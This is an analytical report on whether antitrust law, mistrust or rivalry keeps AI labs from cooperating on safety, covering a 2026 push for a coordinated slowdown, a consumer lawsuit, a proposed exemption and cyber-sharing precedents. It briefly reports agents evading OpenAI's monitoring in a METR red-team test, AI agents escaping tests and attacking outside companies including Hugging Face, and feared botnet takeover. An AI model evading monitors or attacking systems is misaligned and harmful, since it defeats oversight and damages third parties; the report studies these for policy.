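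An assessor can carry information between rival labs that don't talk to each other. Each lab signs its own contract and shows the assessor its unreleased models, records or safeguards. The assessor writes a report, the lab makes any cuts the contract allows, and the rest is public. In October, for example, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on a three-week test. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. Any competitor could then check its own systems for the same gaps.

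An outside assessment carries much less antitrust risk than a shared auditor that orders labs to stop, because its findings do not oblige a competitor to do anything. The findings can still reduce mistrust by making it harder for a lab to exaggerate its precautions. An assessor that works in two labs may also use what it learns in one to decide where to look in the other, though it must keep each lab's secrets.

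Published reports are a slow and incomplete way to inform rival labs. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is too long for an urgent warning, and a redaction may remove the detail that a rival needs to reproduce a failure. To limit the harm from redactions, Anthropic has reviewers state publicly whether they agree with them and whether the missing material affects their disagreements with the company. It requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic may also withhold material from reviewers if sharing it would endanger its legal right to keep it confidential, so some legal barriers remain even without an agreement between labs.

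The arrangements also help explain why labs share so little with each other. An assessor's report, like an email to a rival, creates evidence that a plaintiff could use, and both labs accepted that risk. They also trusted outsiders with sensitive information, so security concerns cannot fully explain their silence towards other labs. Unlike assessors, rivals sell competing products, and antitrust law applies to the labs' dealings with each other, so the comparison does not rule out either of the main explanations, competition and antitrust law.

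### Testing time, release dates and publication

There are few measurements of how labs behave under competition. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. People who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, so the shorter time does not prove that they became less thorough. A lab can lengthen its own tests without an agreement, and antitrust law does not explain the cut.

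No public study appears to have measured whether labs systematically hurry their releases after a rival's. Individual examples are weak evidence because launches are frequent. If a lab's competitors released 20 important models a year at random times, about 32 percent of its own releases would come within a week after one of theirs by chance. Researchers would have to find a higher share than that, and then check whether the hurried models were tested less than the lab had planned.

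A count of safety papers would not be conclusive either, because it leaves out what labs choose not to publish. For example, OpenAI reported more than 50 incidents to California but not to the public. It could have published them without consulting a competitor, so antitrust law cannot explain why it didn't. The company may have feared lawsuits or alarming its customers, or judged some of the incidents too minor to publish.

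## The 2026 attempt to coordinate the pace of development

In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs began publicly discussing whether to slow development together. They had no antitrust exemption, and the US antitrust agencies had still issued no guidance on AI safety. But AI looked more dangerous than it had a year earlier, because AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. The episode shows how labs behaved when a joint slowdown seemed more valuable but the legal risk had not fallen.

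### Five days of public statements

On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that any industry-wide agreement could run into antitrust law.

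Pressure on the labs had been growing all week. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, listed reports that Iran and the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had misused Anthropic's models. Another report revealed that OpenAI agents had carried out a cyberattack before the one on Hugging Face. Workers at leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

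Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

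The essay proposes that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In the essay, Amodei calls for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, Stan reported. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and says a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A waiver alone would only let the labs discuss a slowdown. Each lab would still need a reason to believe that the others were slowing down, which the evaluators are meant to provide.

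No lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. Felstead attributes this to mistrust, but Amodei writes in the essay that a slowdown "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He considers current models far more informative and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the benefit of a pause (*B*) was too small in 2023, regardless of the law or how much the labs trusted each other. This argument is convenient for a company that kept building, but it is consistent with the labs starting to talk after the incidents of 2026 rather than after a change in the law.

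Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He distinguished pacing from stopping and named two ways AI could go very badly (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). These were losing control of powerful systems and concentrating power over AI in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought they would be worth accepting to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing'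 AI Development*, 2026).

The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work therefore probably began in August, soon after the Hugging Face attack and around when OpenAI slowed some of its own training. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

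Amodei and Lehane may have been referring to different conversations. Rivals can compare safety tests with little antitrust risk, but agreeing on how fast to train their models is riskier. Lehane spoke about safety in general and is not reported to have said that the three labs discussed a joint slowdown. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI may not have been one of those companies, or it may have wanted protection for a slowdown but not for talks.

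### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial, according to Stan. The people harmed would be paid subscribers, as Huamani reported, presumably because their subscriptions would improve more slowly for the same price.

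The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, the response to it was the acceptance, and Lehane's statement was the confirmation. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

They also treat the discussion of a waiver as evidence, arguing that the labs asked for one because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it shows intent. By this reasoning, a lab harms its defence whether it takes the antitrust problem seriously or dismisses it, so its safest course is to avoid the subject in public. That would make it harder for labs to ask for legal clarity.

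Asking for an exemption is probably lawful in itself. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. But a judge may still let a jury hear about such lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of the companies' other conduct.

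The labs have a reasonable argument that they made no agreement. Anthropic announced its commitment on evaluators as unilateral, and a company may legally copy a competitor's published policy. Letting in evaluators does not reduce a lab's output. OpenAI had slowed some training in August, before the alleged offer. The weeks of talks are stronger evidence for the plaintiffs because they show direct contact between competitors, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove the contact led to an agreement on pace. SpaceXAI was not one of the three companies Lehane named, so the case against it appears to depend mainly on Musk's public support for Amodei.

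To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the models would have been without an agreement. There is no known ruling on their claims. The defendants would normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case.

### The Schiff–Banks amendment

Two senators had drafted an exemption two months before Amodei's essay. On 13 July Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Press reports call the exemption narrow, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) extends to coordinated delays. It covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

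- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security, public health or safety
- substantially reduce the ability of developers, governments or others responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these harms
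- fall into the hands of certain foreign states, such as China, or companies they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to the first four dangers or that benefits such a state or company

The definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying to distil a model, so labs could use the exemption to share information about many of the copiers they worry about. The exemption might not cover copying by a private company with no government ties unless the copying created one of the other dangers. The list of dangers also omits economic disruption, which Amodei counts among AI's serious risks, so labs could not rely on the exemption to slow down to protect jobs.

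The amendment has different rules for sharing and for delays.

| | Sharing information or help | Coordinating a delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| What labs may exchange | Information, software, hardware, data, staff and other resources | The same |
| Purpose | Dealing with a listed risk | Reducing a listed risk by limiting the release, use, development, training or testing of AI |
| Notice | None required | Written notice to the Attorney General in advance, describing the risk and the proposed restriction |
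| Use for other purposes | No more than an insubstantial part, with internal controls to prevent misuse | The same |
| Explicit exclusions | Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, and exchanging prices or costs | None listed |

The delay clause requires notice but not approval. Information submitted to the Attorney General would be exempt from disclosure, so the public might not find out about a delay this way.

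The clause's wording could cause trouble in court. It protects the exchange of information and help to coordinate a delay, but does not clearly protect the delay itself. The requirement to describe a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that the senators meant it to. Labs would also have to describe the restriction before exchanging information about it, which would make the details hard to negotiate. The clause has no explicit exclusions, but labs could not use a delay as cover for fixing prices, because reducing the risk must be their only purpose. Still, the lack of exclusions would worry anyone who suspects the labs of wanting a cartel.

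The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a lab would have to show that it had probably acted in good faith and only for safety. In the earlier hypothetical example, an exemption that cut the chance of losing from 60 to 10 percent would reduce the cost of a challenge from 200 to 50. Even a lab certain to win would still pay 20 for its defence and have to let the plaintiffs search its files for evidence of other motives. One email from an executive about protecting the company's lead could put its good faith in doubt.

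Reports differ on what became of the amendment. When the senators submitted it, the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which keeps an amendment available for a later vote but does not adopt it. On 15 September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the defence bill, according to Claims Journal. Two days later Gold wrote that senators "had secured" an exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, although the headline used the word "sought". These accounts are compatible, because the House and the Senate prepare separate versions of the bill and may drop a provision before they agree on a common text. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

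A US exemption would not protect the labs under European law. Constantin pointed out that the labs have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. EU law generally leaves companies to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, so a worldwide slowdown would remain legally risky even if Congress approved it.

### The administration's response and the cartel objection

On 14 September, President Trump mocked the labs' push for a slowdown in a series of social media posts and dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". His administration also rejected the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (a moat, in business slang, is an advantage that protects a company from competitors). The White House did not want to impose a slowdown by law either. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised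 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Critics outside the government also suspected the labs' motives. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, includes a demand that the companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" so that they can form a cartel. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat" and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

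A joint slowdown could benefit the leading labs even if AI were harmless. If they all cut spending on training at the same time, each would save money without falling behind. Existing models would stay competitive for longer, and safety rules could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters.

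Karpf still agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao oppose the exemption but suggest how to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. These critics accept much of the rivalry explanation, or at least the need for some cooperation, but not the claim that the labs need protection from antitrust law.

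The labs reply that cooperation on safety is normal and that they have supported regulation. Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had long advocated regulation, even when accused of "regulatory capture", and called on governments to require other labs to admit evaluators too. In the November sequel, he said Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

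None of this rules out a commercial motive, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still profit from slower development. Amodei's promise that labs could slow down without losing their commercial advantage even supports the critics' argument, since established companies would want a cartel to protect that same advantage.

The design of a slowdown would be better evidence of its purpose than the labs' statements. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, whereas a cartel of established companies would try to protect its members' positions. Smaller companies would be free to catch up if limits applied only to the most capable models and ended once those models passed a safety test, but not if every developer had to meet expensive requirements.

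### The accord and the separate slowdowns

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight, all of which it could do without the other companies. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, according to Mascellino.

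All four companies accused in *Buist* are involved in that promise to meet, which came eleven days after the lawsuit. Talks about common standards can carry a moderate antitrust risk, even with the president's support. Mascellino's article appeared the day after the signing, so it does not show whether the companies have met since.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Altman also said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A later listing may reduce the pressure to impress investors, but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private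 funding.

The table shows how far each part of Amodei's September plan had progressed by early December.

| Part of the plan | Who has to agree | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each lab | Each lab and its evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have let them in. |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Rival labs, with government support for some measures | The companies promised to meet about standards. No joint limit on pace is known. |
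| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments | The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. |

The labs made the most progress where they did not need a rival's consent, as all the main explanations predict. The third part of the plan depends on agreement between governments, which antitrust law does not prevent. Governments have not agreed to limit the pace of AI either, so removing the legal barrier between labs might not be enough.

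The labs slowed some of their work, but separately and briefly. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but in September he had written of using an extra year or two.

### Whether the lawsuit stopped the talks

If legal risk was the main obstacle, cooperation between the labs should have fallen after 18 September. It is not publicly known whether the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that the talks stopped, because the plaintiffs built their case on public statements and the defendants' lawyers probably advised saying less. US securities rules also restricted what Anthropic could say while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

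Other joint work continued. In September the companies promised to meet about standards, and in December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on cryptography. This is evidence against the idea that legal risk alone prevents cooperation, but not strong evidence, because the government supported both projects and neither limited the pace of development.

A change in Amodei's wording may reflect more caution about antitrust law. In September Amodei's plan called for AI companies to "coordinate to establish common safety standards" and limits on unchecked progress. In November Amodei summarised that step as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits. A law binding every lab would avoid the allegation in *Buist*. But Amodei had already asked for government support in September, and the new wording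 may only be a shorter summary.

Several other things changed at about the same time as the legal risk.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI slows some training. | The benefit looks larger. |
| 14 September | Trump dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe. | The political cost rises. |
| 18 September | Consumers sue four labs. | The legal cost rises. |
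| 29 September | Trump and the companies sign the accord. | Meeting about safety becomes politically easier. |
| October and November | Outside assessors start work at Anthropic and OpenAI. | Mistrust may fall. |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading. | Falling behind may become more costly. |

Some of these changes made cooperation easier and others made it harder, so the absence of a joint slowdown by December does not show which obstacle mattered most. Three rivals did begin discussing safety without an exemption or new guidance, at a time when the danger had become more obvious, so legal uncertainty was not enough to keep them from talking. It could still have kept them from agreeing to slow down, which would have carried more legal risk and cost them far more commercially.

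If *Buist* reaches discovery, the labs' calendars and emails could show how often their staff met before and after 18 September, and whether they ever discussed a joint limit on training.

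## What labs, their staff and outside experts say

Most evidence of the labs' motives comes from what they and their employees say in public, at least until a court opens the labs' files. They blame legal risk, mistrust and competitive pressure for how little they cooperate on safety, and some doubt that joint action would help. The obstacle they name depends partly on their audience.

### Anthropic's request for antitrust guidance

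In June 2023, Anthropic (2023) asked US regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits, writing that this would "mitigate legal uncertainty and advance shared goals". The request was in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on AI accountability.

In March 2026 Felstead quoted another line about antitrust clarity as something Anthropic had "noted recently", but the International Center for Law & Economics traces it to the 2023 submission. The antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration were still in force then, so the uncertainty began before the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, though the withdrawal may have made it worse.

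The request took Anthropic little effort. It names no project that lawyers had stopped, and it went to an agency that cannot issue antitrust guidance. A lab could now make a more convincing case by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific project. This was hardly an option in 2023, when the Department was not issuing the letters. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out that the process can be quick, as it was for medical suppliers during the pandemic.

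### Anthropic's June 2026 essays

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, argues that AI may soon be able to develop its own successors. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, want the world to have the option of slowing down. They expect that Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same and labs could verify each other's conduct.

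Favaro and Clark mainly blame mistrust for the lack of such a pause. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. A pause would also have to include labs in several countries. A single lab could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which lab was in front.

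The essay does not mention antitrust law. Neither does *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a longer essay by Amodei from the same month. It calls for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

Anthropic's essay on the conditions for a pause did not discuss the law, which suggests that Anthropic may not have seen it as the main obstacle. Felstead replied that the legal difficulty comes before any question of how to design a pause. Anthropic may have left the law out because US law is only a small part of a worldwide problem, or because its lawyers advised silence. By September Amodei was asking for an antitrust waiver, although the law had not changed since June.

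Anthropic's statement about pausing is also weaker than a promise, because it describes what the company expects to do under conditions that do not yet exist. The statement could improve the company's reputation for caution long before anyone could test whether it would pause.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

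The petition's signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own. They gave a different reason, a lack of tools, for why labs don't slow down together. A signer could agree with the whole petition and still believe that antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown.

The list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, when a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. The table shows where the first 1,134 worked. Mowshowitz quotes the calculation behind the shares, which Andrew Trask made using slightly later signer counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

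| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | Not calculated |

Google's share is probably too high, because Trask divided by Google DeepMind's staff alone, although some signers work elsewhere in Google. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Senior people were more likely to sign than the overall shares suggest, and the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

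People chose whether to sign the petition, so the list of signers cannot show what most lab employees think. The petition was also not independent of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. Mowshowitz admired the wording because people with different views of the danger could sign it, but that also makes a signature weak evidence of which obstacle the signer considers most important.

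Of the 70 signers who left comments, about 20 mentioned competition or a race, and only one mentioned antitrust law. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that comment, naming both "competitive dynamics and antitrust regulations" as obstacles to coordination. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote separately that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

This count does not mean that competition matters 20 times as much as law, because the commenters had just read a petition that mentions competitive pressure and not antitrust. Most were researchers or engineers, who may never hear what their company's lawyers advised. Some were also writing about rivalry between countries. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination between American labs was feasible and could be straightforward, and saw an arms race with China as the greater danger.

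Some commenters hoped the petition itself would reduce mistrust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI startup Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people at each lab saw that the others also wanted to slow down. In the trust dilemma between labs A and B, each lab would then think the other more likely to hold back.

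Other signers doubted the benefits of slowing down. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that badly designed pacing could do more harm than good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. People with these views might have opposed a joint slowdown in July even if it had been legal and easy to verify.

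### What surveys have asked

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. They reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of any risk. They put the chance that a competitive race would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures assume that companies and governments take no new measures against the risks. With practical measures in place,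 the estimate for competitive dynamics fell below 10 percent, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 percent.

These experts evidently see the race as a serious danger that better policy could reduce. But they rated risks rather than obstacles to cooperation, so they did not compare rivalry with antitrust law. The study's definition of competitive dynamics also includes races between countries.

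In 2023 Jonas Schuett, one of the two people behind the plan for a coordinated pause, sent a survey with colleagues to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and received 51 replies. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 safety practices listed. These included sharing information about security threats with other labs and letting rival labs' researchers examine powerful models before release.

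Forum members now share some security information, but no two labs are known to have examined each other's unreleased models. The 2023 survey suggests that experts supported the idea, but it covered what labs should do, not what stopped them. Neither survey can therefore settle that question, which lab staff and lawyers would be asked directly in the proposed vignette study.

### What speakers stand to gain

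The table sorts the main reasons by type. The last column lists how the speaker might benefit from giving each reason, but a possible benefit does not mean the speaker is insincere.

| Who spoke, and to whom | Obstacle named | Type | Possible benefit to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to a US agency, 2023 | Unclear antitrust rules | Legal | Protection from lawsuits |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Bloomberg reported in April 2026 | Doubt about what they may share on distillation | Legal | Protection from lawsuits and fewer copiers |
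| Felstead, to policymakers, 2026 | Fear of litigation, even over lawful projects | Legal | Support for proposed reforms |
| Anthropic, to the public, June 2026 | No way to check that rivals have stopped | Mistrust | A reputation for caution |
| Petition signers, to the US government, July 2026 | Pressure not to slow down alone | Competitive | Rules that also bind rivals |
| Song and Sawyer, in petition comments | Badly designed pacing could do harm | Other | Influence over the design |

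Speakers tend to name obstacles that their audience could remove. Regulators can clarify the law, so Anthropic told them about legal uncertainty. Governments can help build an international verification system, so the petition called for one. Inferring a lab's main obstacle from a single document is therefore risky.

An executive who turns down a rival's proposal can easily say that the lawyers objected, and nobody outside the company can check, because legal advice is confidential. Admitting that the project might lose the company customers would be more embarrassing. A lab that wants an antitrust exemption also benefits from emphasising legal barriers.

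Blaming competition is also convenient for labs and their employees. A lab can say its rivals force it to move fast, and employees can worry about the race while still taking part in it. A company that says it would slow down if others did gets some credit for caution while continuing as before.

Outside experts have interests as well. Miller, who argues that existing law gives labs more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests, is a lawyer at a firm that could advise them on how to do so. Members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel answered anonymously, so readers cannot check whom they represent. State politicians can win support by demanding action without bearing the legal risk. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws blamed the labs' "rush" and told them to set up a joint pacing framework immediately.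 That request would not protect the labs from an antitrust suit.

A stated reason is good evidence only if the speaker would be unlikely to give it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks law and competition are equally likely to have stopped a project. Suppose also that a lab that stopped because of the law would blame the law 90 percent of the time, and a lab that stopped for competitive reasons would blame the law 60 percent of the time because that sounds better. Hearing the lab blame the law then raises the probability that law was the real reason only from 50 to 60 percent.

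Suppose the lab applies for a business review letter, which requires it to reveal its plans. If 30 percent of labs with a real legal problem would apply, but only 5 percent of the others, an application would raise the probability that the lab has a real legal problem from 50 percent to about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an action that requires a lab to give something up can be more persuasive than a complaint.

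### Statements that carried a cost

People who leave a lab give up pay and influence. On resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave the criticism some commercial value. Felstead also quotes another safety researcher who left OpenAI and warned that when some labs cut corners to catch up, "this pushes all to speed up". Both statements support the view that competition weakens safety inside a lab, but neither is about a failed joint project.

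Criticising a current employer by name is also risky. Swante Scholz of Google expressed worry in a petition comment that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, thought competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Such remarks were probably riskier at Google than at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the petition.

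OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released a major new model days earlier, and 15 state attorneys general had already questioned its safeguards. Pachocki's warning is more credible because a plaintiff could quote it to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. However, it concerns the danger of continuing, not the reason labs fail to cooperate.

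Amodei's June policy essay came with a promise of "substantial financial backing" for legislation, including a bill that could let the government block Anthropic's models. Paying for such a campaign is stronger evidence that the company wants rules than calling for them. It also fits the view that competition discourages cooperation, because a company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone has a reason to want limits that apply to everyone. But Anthropic might also find strict testing easier to afford than smaller companies would.

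The September remarks about a waiver ended up hurting the speakers, because the plaintiffs in *Buist* used them as evidence, as Stan reported. That harm makes the remarks more credible only if the speakers could foresee it, and Amodei and Altman may not have expected a lawsuit within a week. The remarks by Altman and Lehane still deserve some weight, because saying that OpenAI did not need a waiver for its safety work weakened the case for an exemption that would have benefited the company. But they also had a motive to say it, since OpenAI was already talking to Anthropic and Google and would have wanted those talks to look lawful.

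Few of the people who made these statements against their own interest cite antitrust law as the main obstacle. That is weak evidence against the legal explanation, because the labs' own lawyers, who are best placed to confirm it, cannot normally reveal the advice they gave. Engineers can speak more freely about the competition they see, but many may not know why a joint project never started.

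## What happened in industries where the legal barrier was lowered

Congress lowered the legal barriers to cooperation between rivals in 1984, for joint research, and again in 2015, for sharing information about cyber threats. Both changes resemble what AI labs want. If legal barriers alone were holding companies back, cooperation should have grown after each change. By contrast, nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies set up safety schemes without a special antitrust exemption, and some of these schemes worked much better than others.

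### What the 2015 cybersecurity law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Felstead recommends as a model for AI, covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a way of exploiting a software flaw, and "defensive measures" against them. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies do not violate antitrust law by sharing either with each other for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping each other stop an attack. They do not have to get permission or give notice. PolicyRisk notes that the exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing markets.

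U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) also requires courts to dismiss a lawsuit over sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act's rules. One rule is that the sender must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Information that a company gives the government stays out of public records and keeps its status as a trade secret or privileged document. Regulators may use it to inform cybersecurity rules, but not to punish a company's lawful activities.

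If the Act covered Lab A's email to Lab B about its escaped coding agent, nobody could sue Lab A for sending the email, but the victim of a later accident could still sue over the accident itself. The Act preserves privilege only for information given to the federal government. It creates no duty to act on a warning, but it would not protect Lab B from a negligence suit for ignoring one.

### How much companies shared

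In March 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free scheme that passes cyber threat indicators between members' computers. The table combines figures from two audits by the department's Office of Inspector General. The number of indicators in 2016 comes from *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), and the other figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The non-federal members are mostly companies but include state and foreign bodies.

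| Year | Non-federal members | Federal members | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 |

Membership fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024 while the legal protections stayed the same, so something other than the law caused the fall. The last column mostly reflects what two large contributors did. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, citing what FedScoop described as unspecified security concerns. In 2024 a cybersecurity company joined and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two feeds, while everyone else supplied fewer than 2.3 million.

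Most members only received information. In 2017, 2 of the 188 members contributed indicators, and in 2018, 9 of 252 did. DHS OIG called the small number of contributors the main obstacle to better data. Of 17 members that gave their views, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. The scheme had no dedicated staff, and by 2018 its manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it, which hindered efforts to recruit and support members. Some members reported incompatible file formats or asked for more training. The auditors did not establish why companies left. When they asked 135 members for feedback on 2023 and 2024, only 10 replied.

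The Act reduced *pL* in the rule for joining a project, but the benefit of contributing (*B*) was also small, because a member received everyone else's warnings whether or not it sent any. The members came from many industries, and most had little reason to fear losing customers to one another. Free-riding therefore explains their silence better than law or rivalry does. An exemption for AI labs might likewise produce little sharing if members can take information without giving any.

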